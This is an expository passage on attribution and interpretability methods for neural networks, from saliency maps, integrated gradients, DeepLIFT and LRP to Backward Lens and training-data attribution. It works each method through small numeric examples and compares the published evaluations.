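Here M is the map produced by any gradient-based method, and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that σ works best at about 10–20% of the range of pixel values. With plain gradients, each run computes true derivatives, but most of them are taken at altered inputs.

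Whether the noise solves saturation depends on its size, which the user chooses. In the one-input example at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.5 moves x below 1 in about 2.3% of copies, so the average gradient is only 0.023. With σ = 1, the average is about 0.16.

Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. For example, half of the noisy copies of a fully white pixel are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add noise of their own to almost every SmoothGrad map, and estimates this added noise at up to 12.62%. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method, found that adding noise during training also made the maps sharper, and that adding it both during training and when computing the maps gave the clearest results. So some of the speckle comes from the function the network has learned, and smoothing it away may hide how the network responds to small changes.

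### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues solve saturation by averaging gradients along a path that starts where the feature is absent. *Integrated gradients* moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average derivative of the output F with respect to feature i as α goes from 0 to 1. The method multiplies this average by the total change in the feature.

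For the small network at (2, 1) with a baseline of 0, the points on the path are (2α, α). Along this path, z₁ = α, which is positive after the start, and z₂ = 3α − 4, which is always negative. The gradient is therefore constant at (3, −3), and the scores are (3·2, −3·1) = (6, −3), the same as for gradient times input.

In the saturation example, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and the score is ½·2 = 1. In the version with two redundant inputs, each input gets a score of ½.

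All of these scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called *completeness*. It holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the feature's derivative times its change, and adding up the steps gives the full change. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader interpret each score as a share of the change in output. This is particularly useful when the output is a meaningful number, such as an insurance premium.

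A complete explanation can still divide the credit badly among the inputs, because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. At (2, 1), for example, the scores (6, −3), (4.5, −1.5) and (3, 0) all add up to 3.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points, and completeness can be used to check the result. At (4, 1), the second gate is open only for the last fifth of the path, so the average gradient is (3.4, −2.6) and the exact scores are (13.6, −2.6). Using just two points, α = 0.5 and α = 1, gives (16, −2). These scores add up to 14 instead of 11, so the user knows that more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

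They also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicted whether molecules were active against a target, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led them to a design flaw that prevented the network from telling such atoms apart. In a network that classified questions, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. These cases are good evidence that the scores can help with debugging, though they don't establish that every score is right.

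### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues address saturation and thresholds without averaging many gradients. *DeepLIFT* runs the network forward on both the input and a baseline, and records the difference Δ in every activation. It then makes one backward pass with *multipliers*, which are ratios of finite changes:

- At a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight.
- At a ReLU, the multiplier is ΔReLU(z)/Δz. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the *Rescale rule*.

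Multipliers combine like derivatives in the chain rule, and an input's score is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline. At (4, 1) with a baseline of 0, z₁ and h₁ both rise from 0 to 3, so the first multiplier is 1. z₂ rises from −4 to 1 while h₂ rises from 0 to 1, so the second multiplier is 1/5. The multiplier for x₁ is 3·1 + 2·⅕ = 3.4, and the one for x₂ is −3·1 + 2·⅕ = −2.6. The scores are (13.6, −2.6), the same as those from integrated gradients on this network.

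The Rescale rule has trouble when inputs interact. The function min(x₁, x₂) can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1) with a baseline of 0, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both attribute the whole output of 1 to x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, because the output would be 0 if either input were 0.

Their *RevealCancel rule* handles the positive and negative parts of a ReLU's input separately. If these parts are Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ and the baseline value is z⁰, the change credited to the positive part is

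½[ReLU(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(z⁰)] + ½[ReLU(z⁰ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − ReLU(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

The formula for the negative part swaps Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. In the min example, Δ⁺ = 3 and Δ⁻ = −1, so the positive part gets ½·3 + ½·2 = 2.5 and the negative part gets −0.5. The scores are then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. For the small network at (2, 1), this rule gives (4.5, −1.5), the same as the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on a network that recognised handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to remove, aiming to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel moved the network's output towards the target digit more than the other backward methods did. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so saturation may not have been a serious problem for this network.

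A second test used simulated DNA with two known patterns, and one of the network's tasks was to detect whether both were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave no positive credit to a strong copy of one pattern. RevealCancel did not have this problem. This test is stronger evidence because Shrikumar and colleagues inserted the patterns themselves and so knew where they were. But the task depended on a combination of features, which RevealCancel was designed to detect.

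#### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different explanations for networks that always produce the same output. They call the opposite property *implementation invariance*. Their example consists of these two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), f and g both return 1. With a baseline of 0, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, whereas integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Derivatives are unaffected by how a function is divided into layers because they obey the chain rule exactly, which ratios of finite changes generally don't.

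How much this objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that without this property, scores may carry information about the architecture. That is a fault if the explanation is meant to show how outputs depend on inputs, but someone studying how a network reaches its output may want the explanation to reflect the layers.

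### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide a classifier's output among the pixels instead of measuring its sensitivity to them. LRP starts with the output score itself and calls it *relevance*. Each unit k then passes its relevance Rₖ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed on the forward pass:

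Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ)] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of the lower unit, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k, and bₖ is the bias of unit k. ReLUs pass relevance through unchanged. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the aim is *conservation*, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output score.

For the small network at (2, 1), relevance starts at 3. The first hidden unit contributed 3·1 = 3 to the output and the second contributed 0, so their relevances are 3 and 0. The first unit's input was z₁ = 2 − 1 = 1, so x₁ gets a score of (2/1)·3 = 6 and x₂ gets (−1/1)·3 = −3.

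Shrikumar and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks when its denominators include the biases. At (4, 1), both methods give (20, −1), and LRP assigns the remaining −8 to the bias. If the denominators leave out the bias, LRP divides the −8 between the inputs, and the scores become (13.6, −2.6).

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids saturation and lacks implementation invariance. Neither claim is true of the version with biases in the denominators. In the saturation example, the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so x gets a relevance of 0. This version also gives (3, −1) for both f and g. Leaving out the biases gives the same conflicting scores as DeepLIFT, so criticisms of LRP should specify which rule they address.

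The division becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The *ε-rule* adds a small number ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to the denominator. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues explain in *Robust Explainability* (2021) that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict one another, which makes the map less noisy. The rule also breaks conservation. With ε = 1, the scores at (2, 1) are (2.25, −1.125), which add up to only 1.125. Another rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In its simplest form it ignores the negative ones, so x₁ gets all 3 units and x₂ gets none. Researchers often combine rules. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final layer and a rule that separates positive and negative contributions in the layers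 below.

#### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Deep Taylor decomposition* gives some of these rules a mathematical basis. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and finds a *root point*, a set of those activations at which the relevance would be zero. Each lower unit's share of the relevance is the difference between its activation and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope there. The slopes are derivatives of this local function, but the method passes relevance between layers rather than derivatives.

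In the small network at (2, 1), all the relevance comes from the first hidden unit and equals 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It is zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so there are many possible root points:

| Root point | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, −3) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The first result matches basic LRP, and the second matches the rule that ignores negative contributions. The third, which comes from the nearest root point, gives x₂ positive credit even though raising x₂ lowers the output. Deep Taylor decomposition thus explains where different LRP rules come from, but it still requires choosing a root point at each unit.

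### The methods side by side

The baseline in this table is 0 for methods that need one. The signal at the output is 1 for the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and plain gradients.

| Method | What it passes down | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | True derivatives | (3, −3) | (5, −1) |
| Deconvnet | Modified derivatives | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | Modified derivatives | (3, −3) | (5, −1) |
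| Gradient times input | True derivatives | (6, −3) | (20, −1) |
| SmoothGrad | True derivatives at noisy inputs | Depends on the noise | Depends on the noise |
| Integrated gradients | True derivatives along a path | (6, −3) | (13.6, −2.6) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Ratios of finite changes | (6, −3) | (13.6, −2.6) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Ratios of finite changes | (4.5, −1.5) | (12.1, −1.1) |
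| LRP, biases in the denominators | Relevance | (6, −3) | (20, −1) |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Relevance | (3, 0) | (10.6, 0.4) |

Whether a method passes back true derivatives doesn't determine what its scores mean. Integrated gradients uses them and DeepLIFT doesn't, but their scores agree in this example. At (4, 1), the scores for x₁ range from 5 to 20 across methods, even though the network and input are the same.

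### The choice of baseline and path

Like occlusion and Shapley values, integrated gradients depends on the baseline. At (2, 1), a baseline of 0 for both inputs gives attributions of (6, −3), a baseline of 1 gives (3, 0), and a baseline of 3 gives about (−4.33, 3.33).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text, they use embeddings of zero. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They also warn that an output near zero isn't enough. A slight alteration to a photograph can make a network give a class a score of zero, but using the altered photograph as a baseline would mix its features into the explanation.

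Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence. They also argue that using plain gradients, which need no baseline, doesn't avoid the problem, because gradients describe only what happens right around the input. Their defense of baselines is persuasive only where there is a natural comparison.

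Another approach is to average over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes *expected gradients*, which does this for integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP, which does it for DeepLIFT. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. Averaging the three baselines above gives about (1.56, 0.11), which adds up to 3 − 4/3 ≈ 1.67. No single baseline determines the result, but the user still has to choose which baselines to include. *Propagating Transparency* (Somani, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) lists other versions, including one that uses blurred copies of the image, which can introduce artefacts.

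The path is a separate choice. The Shapley values for this network average the attributions from two other paths, which start at a baseline of 0 and change one input at a time. These paths give (6, −3) and (3, 0), and both satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a uniqueness result. If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function, but Shapley values also guarantee it by averaging over several paths. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

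Later proofs derive integrated gradients from other sets of assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this a stronger case for choosing integrated gradients over other path methods, but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The uniqueness results therefore can't show whether to use a path method at all, and they don't specify which baseline to use.

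### Transformers

The older propagation rules assume that each layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. Transformers break this assumption in their attention and normalisation layers.

An attention layer multiplies each value by an attention weight, and the network computes both from the input. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input credits the weight with 4·0.5 = 2 and the value with 0.5·4 = 2, so the total is 4, twice the output. One remedy is to treat the attention weight as a constant and give all the credit to the value. This brings the total back to 2, but it leaves out the tokens that made the model attend to that value.

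The softmax that produces the attention weights causes another problem. If two tokens have attention scores of 0, softmax still gives each a weight of 0.5. The output to be explained is then positive, but there is no nonzero score to assign it to.

Normalisation layers divide a list of activations by a measure of their overall size. Suppose a layer divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, and the output of interest is the first result, 0.85. Gradient times input assigns about 0.54 to the first activation and −0.54 to the second, so the relevance is 0.85 at the layer's output but totals 0 at its input. The two values cancel because doubling both activations would leave the output unchanged.

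*AttnLRP*, a version of LRP for transformers from 2024, uses a different rule for each of these operations:

- **Products.** It divides relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. In the example above, each gets 1.
- **Softmax.** If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ is the resulting weight and Rᵢ is the relevance arriving at that weight, then xᵢ receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).
- **Normalisation.** It passes relevance through unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. In the example, the first activation gets 0.85 and the second gets 0.

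AttnLRP still uses the ε-rule for ordinary weighted sums. It can assign relevance to tokens for their effect on the attention weights as well as for the values they supply, and it needs only one backward pass.

The equal division has some justification, since integrated gradients and Shapley values also divide a product equally when both factors have a baseline of 0. However, the attention weights can't all be 0, because softmax makes them add up to 1.

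Another weakness is that the softmax rule divides relevance differently when the same constant is added to every attention score, even though this doesn't change the model's output. Suppose the scores are (2, 0), which give attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight. The rule passes about 0.24 to the first score and 0 to the second, leaving 0.76 unassigned. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the rule now passes about 1.43 to the first score and −1.19 to the second. The total is still about 0.24.

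Integrated gradients needs no special rules for transformers because it uses ordinary derivatives, but normalisation can make the integral hard to approximate. If a path starts at zero and passes through the normalisation layer in the example, the output reaches 0.85 almost immediately and then stays there. Evenly spaced points can miss the whole change, and the scores then add up to roughly 0. The completeness check detects this error, but correcting it requires many more points close to the baseline.

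## Methods that use the training signal

Saliency maps and relevance scores treat the weights as fixed and trace the output back to the input. Training instead uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which the backward pass also computes. On one view, the backward pass therefore holds information of its own, namely what an update would store in the network.

### What an update writes

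Suppose the desired output of the small network at (2, 1) is 1 and its actual output is 3. With the loss ½(y − 1)², the error signal at the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying it by the hidden activations, (1, 0), gives a gradient of (2, 0) for the output weights. The first hidden unit's gate is open, so the error signal at z₁ is 2 times the output weight of 3, or 6. The gradient for that unit's weights is 6 times the input (2, 1), or (12, 6). The second hidden unit's gate is shut, so the gradient for its weights is zero.

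Since (12, 6) is a multiple of the input, a training step subtracts a scaled copy of the input from the unit's weights. With a step size of 0.01, the weights go from (1, −1) to (0.88, −1.06), and z₁ at the same input falls from 1 to 0.7. At any input (x₁, x₂), the update changes z₁ by −0.06·(2x₁ + x₂), so it has the same effect at (1, 3) as at (2, 1), and no effect at (1, −2).

The copied input comes from the forward pass, but the 6 also depends on the desired output. In the earlier example, where the desired output was 5, the error signal at z₁ was −6, so the step added the copy instead of subtracting it. You can't tell from a forward pass on (2, 1) alone whether the step will add or subtract the copy.

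### Backward Lens

Katz and colleagues used this product of input and error signal to interpret the gradients of language models. They studied the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) in each transformer layer, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix, FF₁, usually expands the hidden state to about four times its length, and the second, FF₂, brings it back to the original length. For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient for either matrix W is

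∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + ⋯ + xₙᵀδₙ

where xᵢ is the matrix's input at token i and δᵢ is the error signal at its output. Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, so someone interpreting its gradient directly would have 4,096 lists of numbers to read. The formula reduces this to n pairs of lists.

Katz and colleagues decode these lists with the logit lens, which works only on lists of the same length as the hidden state. In FF₁ only the inputs xᵢ have that length, and in FF₂ only the error signals δᵢ do. Backward Lens therefore decodes something new only in FF₂, because the FF₁ inputs are ordinary forward-pass activations.

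An error signal might decode into words because it starts as a weighted sum of token embeddings. The backward pass begins with each token's probability, minus 1 for the target token, and passing these numbers back through the unembedding matrix gives the sum. Suppose a model completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona" at a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" at 0.01, and the new target is "Paris". The embedding of "Barcelona" then has a weight of 0.6 and that of "Paris" −0.99. Training subtracts the gradient, so the update adds the direction for "Paris" and removes some of the direction for "Barcelona". Because the target's weight is negative, the target should appear among the *least* probable tokens when the lens decodes the error signal.

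Katz and colleagues tested this on several sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 2 7B. They ran one backward pass for each of 100 prompts, taking the prompts and new answers from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's facts. In most layers, the error signal at the prompt's last token ranked the target among the least probable tokens, though the pattern was weaker in the first few layers. For the Messi prompt in Llama 2, "Barcelona" was the most probable token at the last position and "Paris" was the second least probable. "France" was among the least probable at the end of Messi's name.

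Most error signals were close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the large ones were at the tokens naming the prompt's subject in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Decoding a near-zero signal gives the same few odd tokens as decoding a list of zeros, so a reader has to check the size of a signal before interpreting the decoded tokens.

Katz and colleagues call the mechanism "imprint and shift". The update imprints the prompt on FF₁ by adding copies of xᵢ to its neurons or subtracting them, so the neurons respond more or less strongly when the same input appears again. It then shifts the output of FF₂ towards the target's embedding. The imprint corresponds, at a larger scale, to subtracting a multiple of (2, 1) in the small network.

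The derivation in Backward Lens ignores normalisation layers and assumes plain gradient descent on one prompt. Common training algorithms such as Adam rescale the gradient, and training from scratch also changes the embeddings. Backward Lens is therefore informative about how a single correction changes a model's weights, but much less informative about how the model stored the facts it learned over billions of words.

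#### Editing without a backward pass

If the update to FF₂ is mostly the target's embedding multiplied by the last token's input, it should be possible to write it without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tried this with a method they call *forward pass shifting*. It runs the prompt forward once, records the last token's input xₙ at a chosen layer, and changes the matrix to

FF₂ + η·xₙᵀe

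where e is the target token's embedding and η is a step size. They made 1,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and measured accuracy on the edited prompt, on paraphrases of it, and on related prompts whose answers should have stayed the same:

| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Related prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning the MLP in layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
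| Forward pass shifting in layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME, a specialised editing method | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |

Forward pass shifting performs similarly to fine-tuning the same layer on all three measures, including the damage to related prompts. This would be expected if the target's embedding made up most of what fine-tuning adds to that layer. The scores may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Katz and colleagues chose the layer and step size that did best on this benchmark. They also warn that such an edit may only push the output towards an answer without changing the information the model stores about the subject, and the low score on paraphrases is consistent with that.

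The result also weakens the claim that the backward pass has information of its own. At layer 35, the desired answer and the unembedding matrix were enough to approximate the useful part of the error signal, so the forward pass was mainly missing the desired answer.

### A counterexample to observation 3.1

Backward Lens contradicts Søgaard's observation 3.1, that local backward methods are always attribution methods, which score the input. It is local under his definition because it fits no parameters and works on a single prompt, and it is backward because it needs error signals. But it ranks the vocabulary for each layer and position. "Paris" was not in the prompt about Messi, so its rank can't be a score for part of the input. Backward Lens also contradicts observation 3.4, that only forward methods are used to compare layers on individual inputs.

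Søgaard's argument for 3.1 relied on the premise that a backward pass doesn't produce a distribution over outputs, but applying the logit lens to an error signal produces one. The decoded signals from the upper layers also seem to contradict his claim that "pre-input quantities are not interpretable".

Søgaard wrote that backward explanations concern training dynamics, which describes Backward Lens better than it describes a saliency map. So 3.1 can't easily be defended by saying that Backward Lens explains an update and not a prediction. A defender of 3.1 could add that the size of each error signal attributes the update to particular prompt tokens, which is true but doesn't account for the decoded words.

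Søgaard called Observation 3.1 empirical, and the counterexample, Backward Lens, appeared two years after his paper. The definitions of his four classes don't depend on the observation, so they can stay as they are. But Backward Lens shows that a backward pass can support kinds of explanation other than a heat map over the input.

### Tracing an output to training examples

An update based on one example also changes the network's loss on others. *Training-data attribution* uses this to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output.

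Suppose the network takes one training step on the input (2, 1), with a desired output of 1, and the case to explain, called the *query*, is (2, 0), with a desired output of 5. The network's output for the query is 6. The gradients for the first hidden unit's weights are (12, 6) for the training example and (6, 0) for the query, and those for the output weights are (2, 0) in both cases. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 12·6 + 6·0 + 2·2 + 0·0 = 76. With a step size of 0.001 and fixed biases, the query's loss should fall by about 0.076. It actually falls by about 0.073, from 0.5 to 0.427.

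*TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up such products over training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(θₖ, z′)·∇L(θₖ, z)

z is the training example, z′ is the query, θₖ is the network's weights at the k-th *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights), and ηₖ is the step size at that point. The sum over checkpoints is an approximation, because an exact calculation would need the weights at every step that used z. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) groups TracIn with methods that score examples by the similarity of their gradients and ignore second derivatives. Søgaard lists TracIn as global and influence functions as local, although neither fits new parameters.

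#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a query would change if someone retrained the network without a given example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the estimate as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with all derivatives taken at the final weights. The part H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where H is the Hessian, is the earlier formula for the change in the trained weights. It has lost its minus sign because the example now becomes less important instead of more. Multiplying by ∇L(z′), the query's gradient, converts this change in the weights into a change in the query's loss.

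A positive score means that removing z should raise the query's loss, by about I(z, z′)/n for n training examples.

A model with two weights shows what the Hessian, H, contributes. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on 100 examples, 90 with input (1, 0) and 10 with input (0, 1). The loss is half the mean squared error, so the best w₁ is the average target of the 90 examples and the best w₂ is the average target of the 10. H is diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.1.

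Suppose a query and a training example have the same input, and the prediction is 1 too high for both. The product of their gradients is 1 whether they belong to the common type or the rare one, but the influence is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the common type and 1/0.1 = 10 for the rare type. The estimated increase in the query's loss from removing the training example is 0.011 for the common type and 0.1 for the rare type. Retraining without the example gives increases of 0.011 and 0.117. The product of gradients doesn't reflect that one example out of 10 matters more than one out of 90.

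Calculating H⁻¹ was easy with two weights, but GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries, and inverting it would take even more work than storing it.

The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, where the Hessian is positive definite. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks rarely meet these conditions, and that with the usual adjustments the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

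#### Approximations for language models

Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid the full Hessian. All three compress the gradients first and rescale the result so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate.

*GradSim* replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves only the similarity of the two gradients. *TrackStar* estimates the curvature from how gradient entries vary together, using a separate matrix for each block of weights. This estimate takes one extra pass over the training data.

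*K-FAC*, like Backward Lens, relies on a layer's gradient being a product of its inputs and error signals. It approximates the layer's curvature with one table for the inputs and another for the error signals. For an MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, the full curvature table would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have about 17.8 million in total. *EK-FAC* adds a correction that takes another pass over the data.

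Other methods reduce the number of weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* names DataInf, LESS and LoGra, which use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that represents changes to a large matrix with far fewer numbers.

### Retraining without the examples

The direct test of an attribution score is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the model and measure the change. Random variation in training, such as in the starting weights and the order of the data, can easily hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) therefore repeated the test with 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one GPT-2 small model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different example. Measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs.

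Most studies remove groups of training examples or use a proxy that takes less compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the *tail-patch score*, which measures how much the top-ranked examples raise the probability the model assigns to a text. It then validates the score by retraining the model from scratch without those examples.

#### Why standard scores miss known sources

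In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents stating invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The researchers therefore knew which documents had taught the model each fact. For each fact stated in N documents, they measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

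As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25, a search formula that only matches words, did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two features of the standard score. First, it averages over every token in a document, though only a few tokens state the fact. Second, the usual loss, −log p, gives very small gradients for tokens the model already predicts confidently. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the *negative log-odds*, −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so a token that states the fact can contribute almost nothing.

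They therefore switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a plain product of gradients (*Grad-Dot*) found 1% of the correct documents. Using only the top tokens raised this to 30%, using only the log-odds gradient raised it to 35%, and both together raised it to 100%.

Yu and colleagues then retrained models on an existing fact-tracing benchmark without the highest-ranked documents. The table gives the drop in factual accuracy when they removed the largest number of documents, averaged over eight retraining runs:

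| Method | Standard score (%) | Modified score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 23 |

The modified TRAK uses only the new loss, while the other two use both changes. A larger drop means the removed documents mattered more, so these results are more convincing than the share of correct documents found. But each result comes from removing a whole set of documents, so it can't confirm the score of any single one.

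The log-odds gradient succeeds even though training didn't use it, which fits slightly awkwardly with the idea of reading the training signal. At the final weights, the gradient of the real loss on an example measures how that example would still change the model. This gradient may be very small for a document that taught the model a fact early in training.

#### Controlled training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested which abilities depend on certain training sentences. They trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy on test pairs fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to remove. In the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with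 enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

Sindlinger and colleagues then used only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one. For the largest model trained on general text, the best results were:

| Property | Share of the top 10 sentences with the property (%) |
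|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers such as "few" | 86 |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negation | Up to 51 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30 |
| Facts | 35 |

The best share for facts in the Wikipedia model was only 26%. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found every reflexive but did worse than the best gradient method on facts.

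A low share doesn't necessarily mean the scores were wrong. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to complete "the boy hurt himself", even though it contains no reflexive. But some of the errors came from the method. In K-FAC's results for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the rescaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

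Results on larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents in the top 500 for only 30–55% of factual queries. They also cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found TrackStar worse than BM25 at retrieving documents that state a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

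Influence scores are useful for finding a set of documents worth examining or removing. They are not yet reliable enough to establish that a particular document caused a particular output, which someone would need to show before paying or blaming the document's author.

### Pruned and sparse networks

The methods in Søgaard's global backward class, which include gradient-based pruning and dynamic sparse training, use the training signal to change the model. Even if the resulting sparse network is easier to interpret, it may not explain the original network.

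A common pruning rule scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. For the small network at (2, 1) with a desired output of 1, the output weights score 3·2 = 6 and 2·0 = 0. The weights into the second hidden unit also score 0. The rule therefore removes this unit and leaves

y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

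The pruned network matches the original wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 4, but at (2, 3) it outputs 0 while the original outputs 2. It therefore explains the original only for inputs like those in the pruning sample. Søgaard describes this limit when he says that global methods can at best be ε-faithful.

The scores can also be poor estimates. The weight from x₁ into the first hidden unit scores 1·12 = 12, an estimate that removing it would lower the loss by 12. But the loss starts at only 2, and removing the weight shuts the gate and lowers the loss to 0.5.

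Many pruning methods, including lottery tickets, retrain what remains, and this can make the outputs match for the wrong reason. Suppose retraining changes the pruned network to

y = ReLU(1.75x₁ − 0.5x₂)

The simpler network outputs 3 at (2, 1) and 2 at (2, 3), as the original does. If these two inputs are the sample, the fit is perfect by Søgaard's measure. But the simpler network uses one hidden unit for both inputs, while the original uses a different unit for each. The networks also disagree at (4, 1), where the simpler one outputs 6.5 and the original outputs 11. Even perfect agreement on a sample isn't evidence that two networks work in the same way.

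With dynamic sparse training, there may be no separate original network to explain, because the sparse network is the one in use. Its predictions can be easier to follow if it is small enough to read, but a network that keeps 1% of a billion weights still has ten million.

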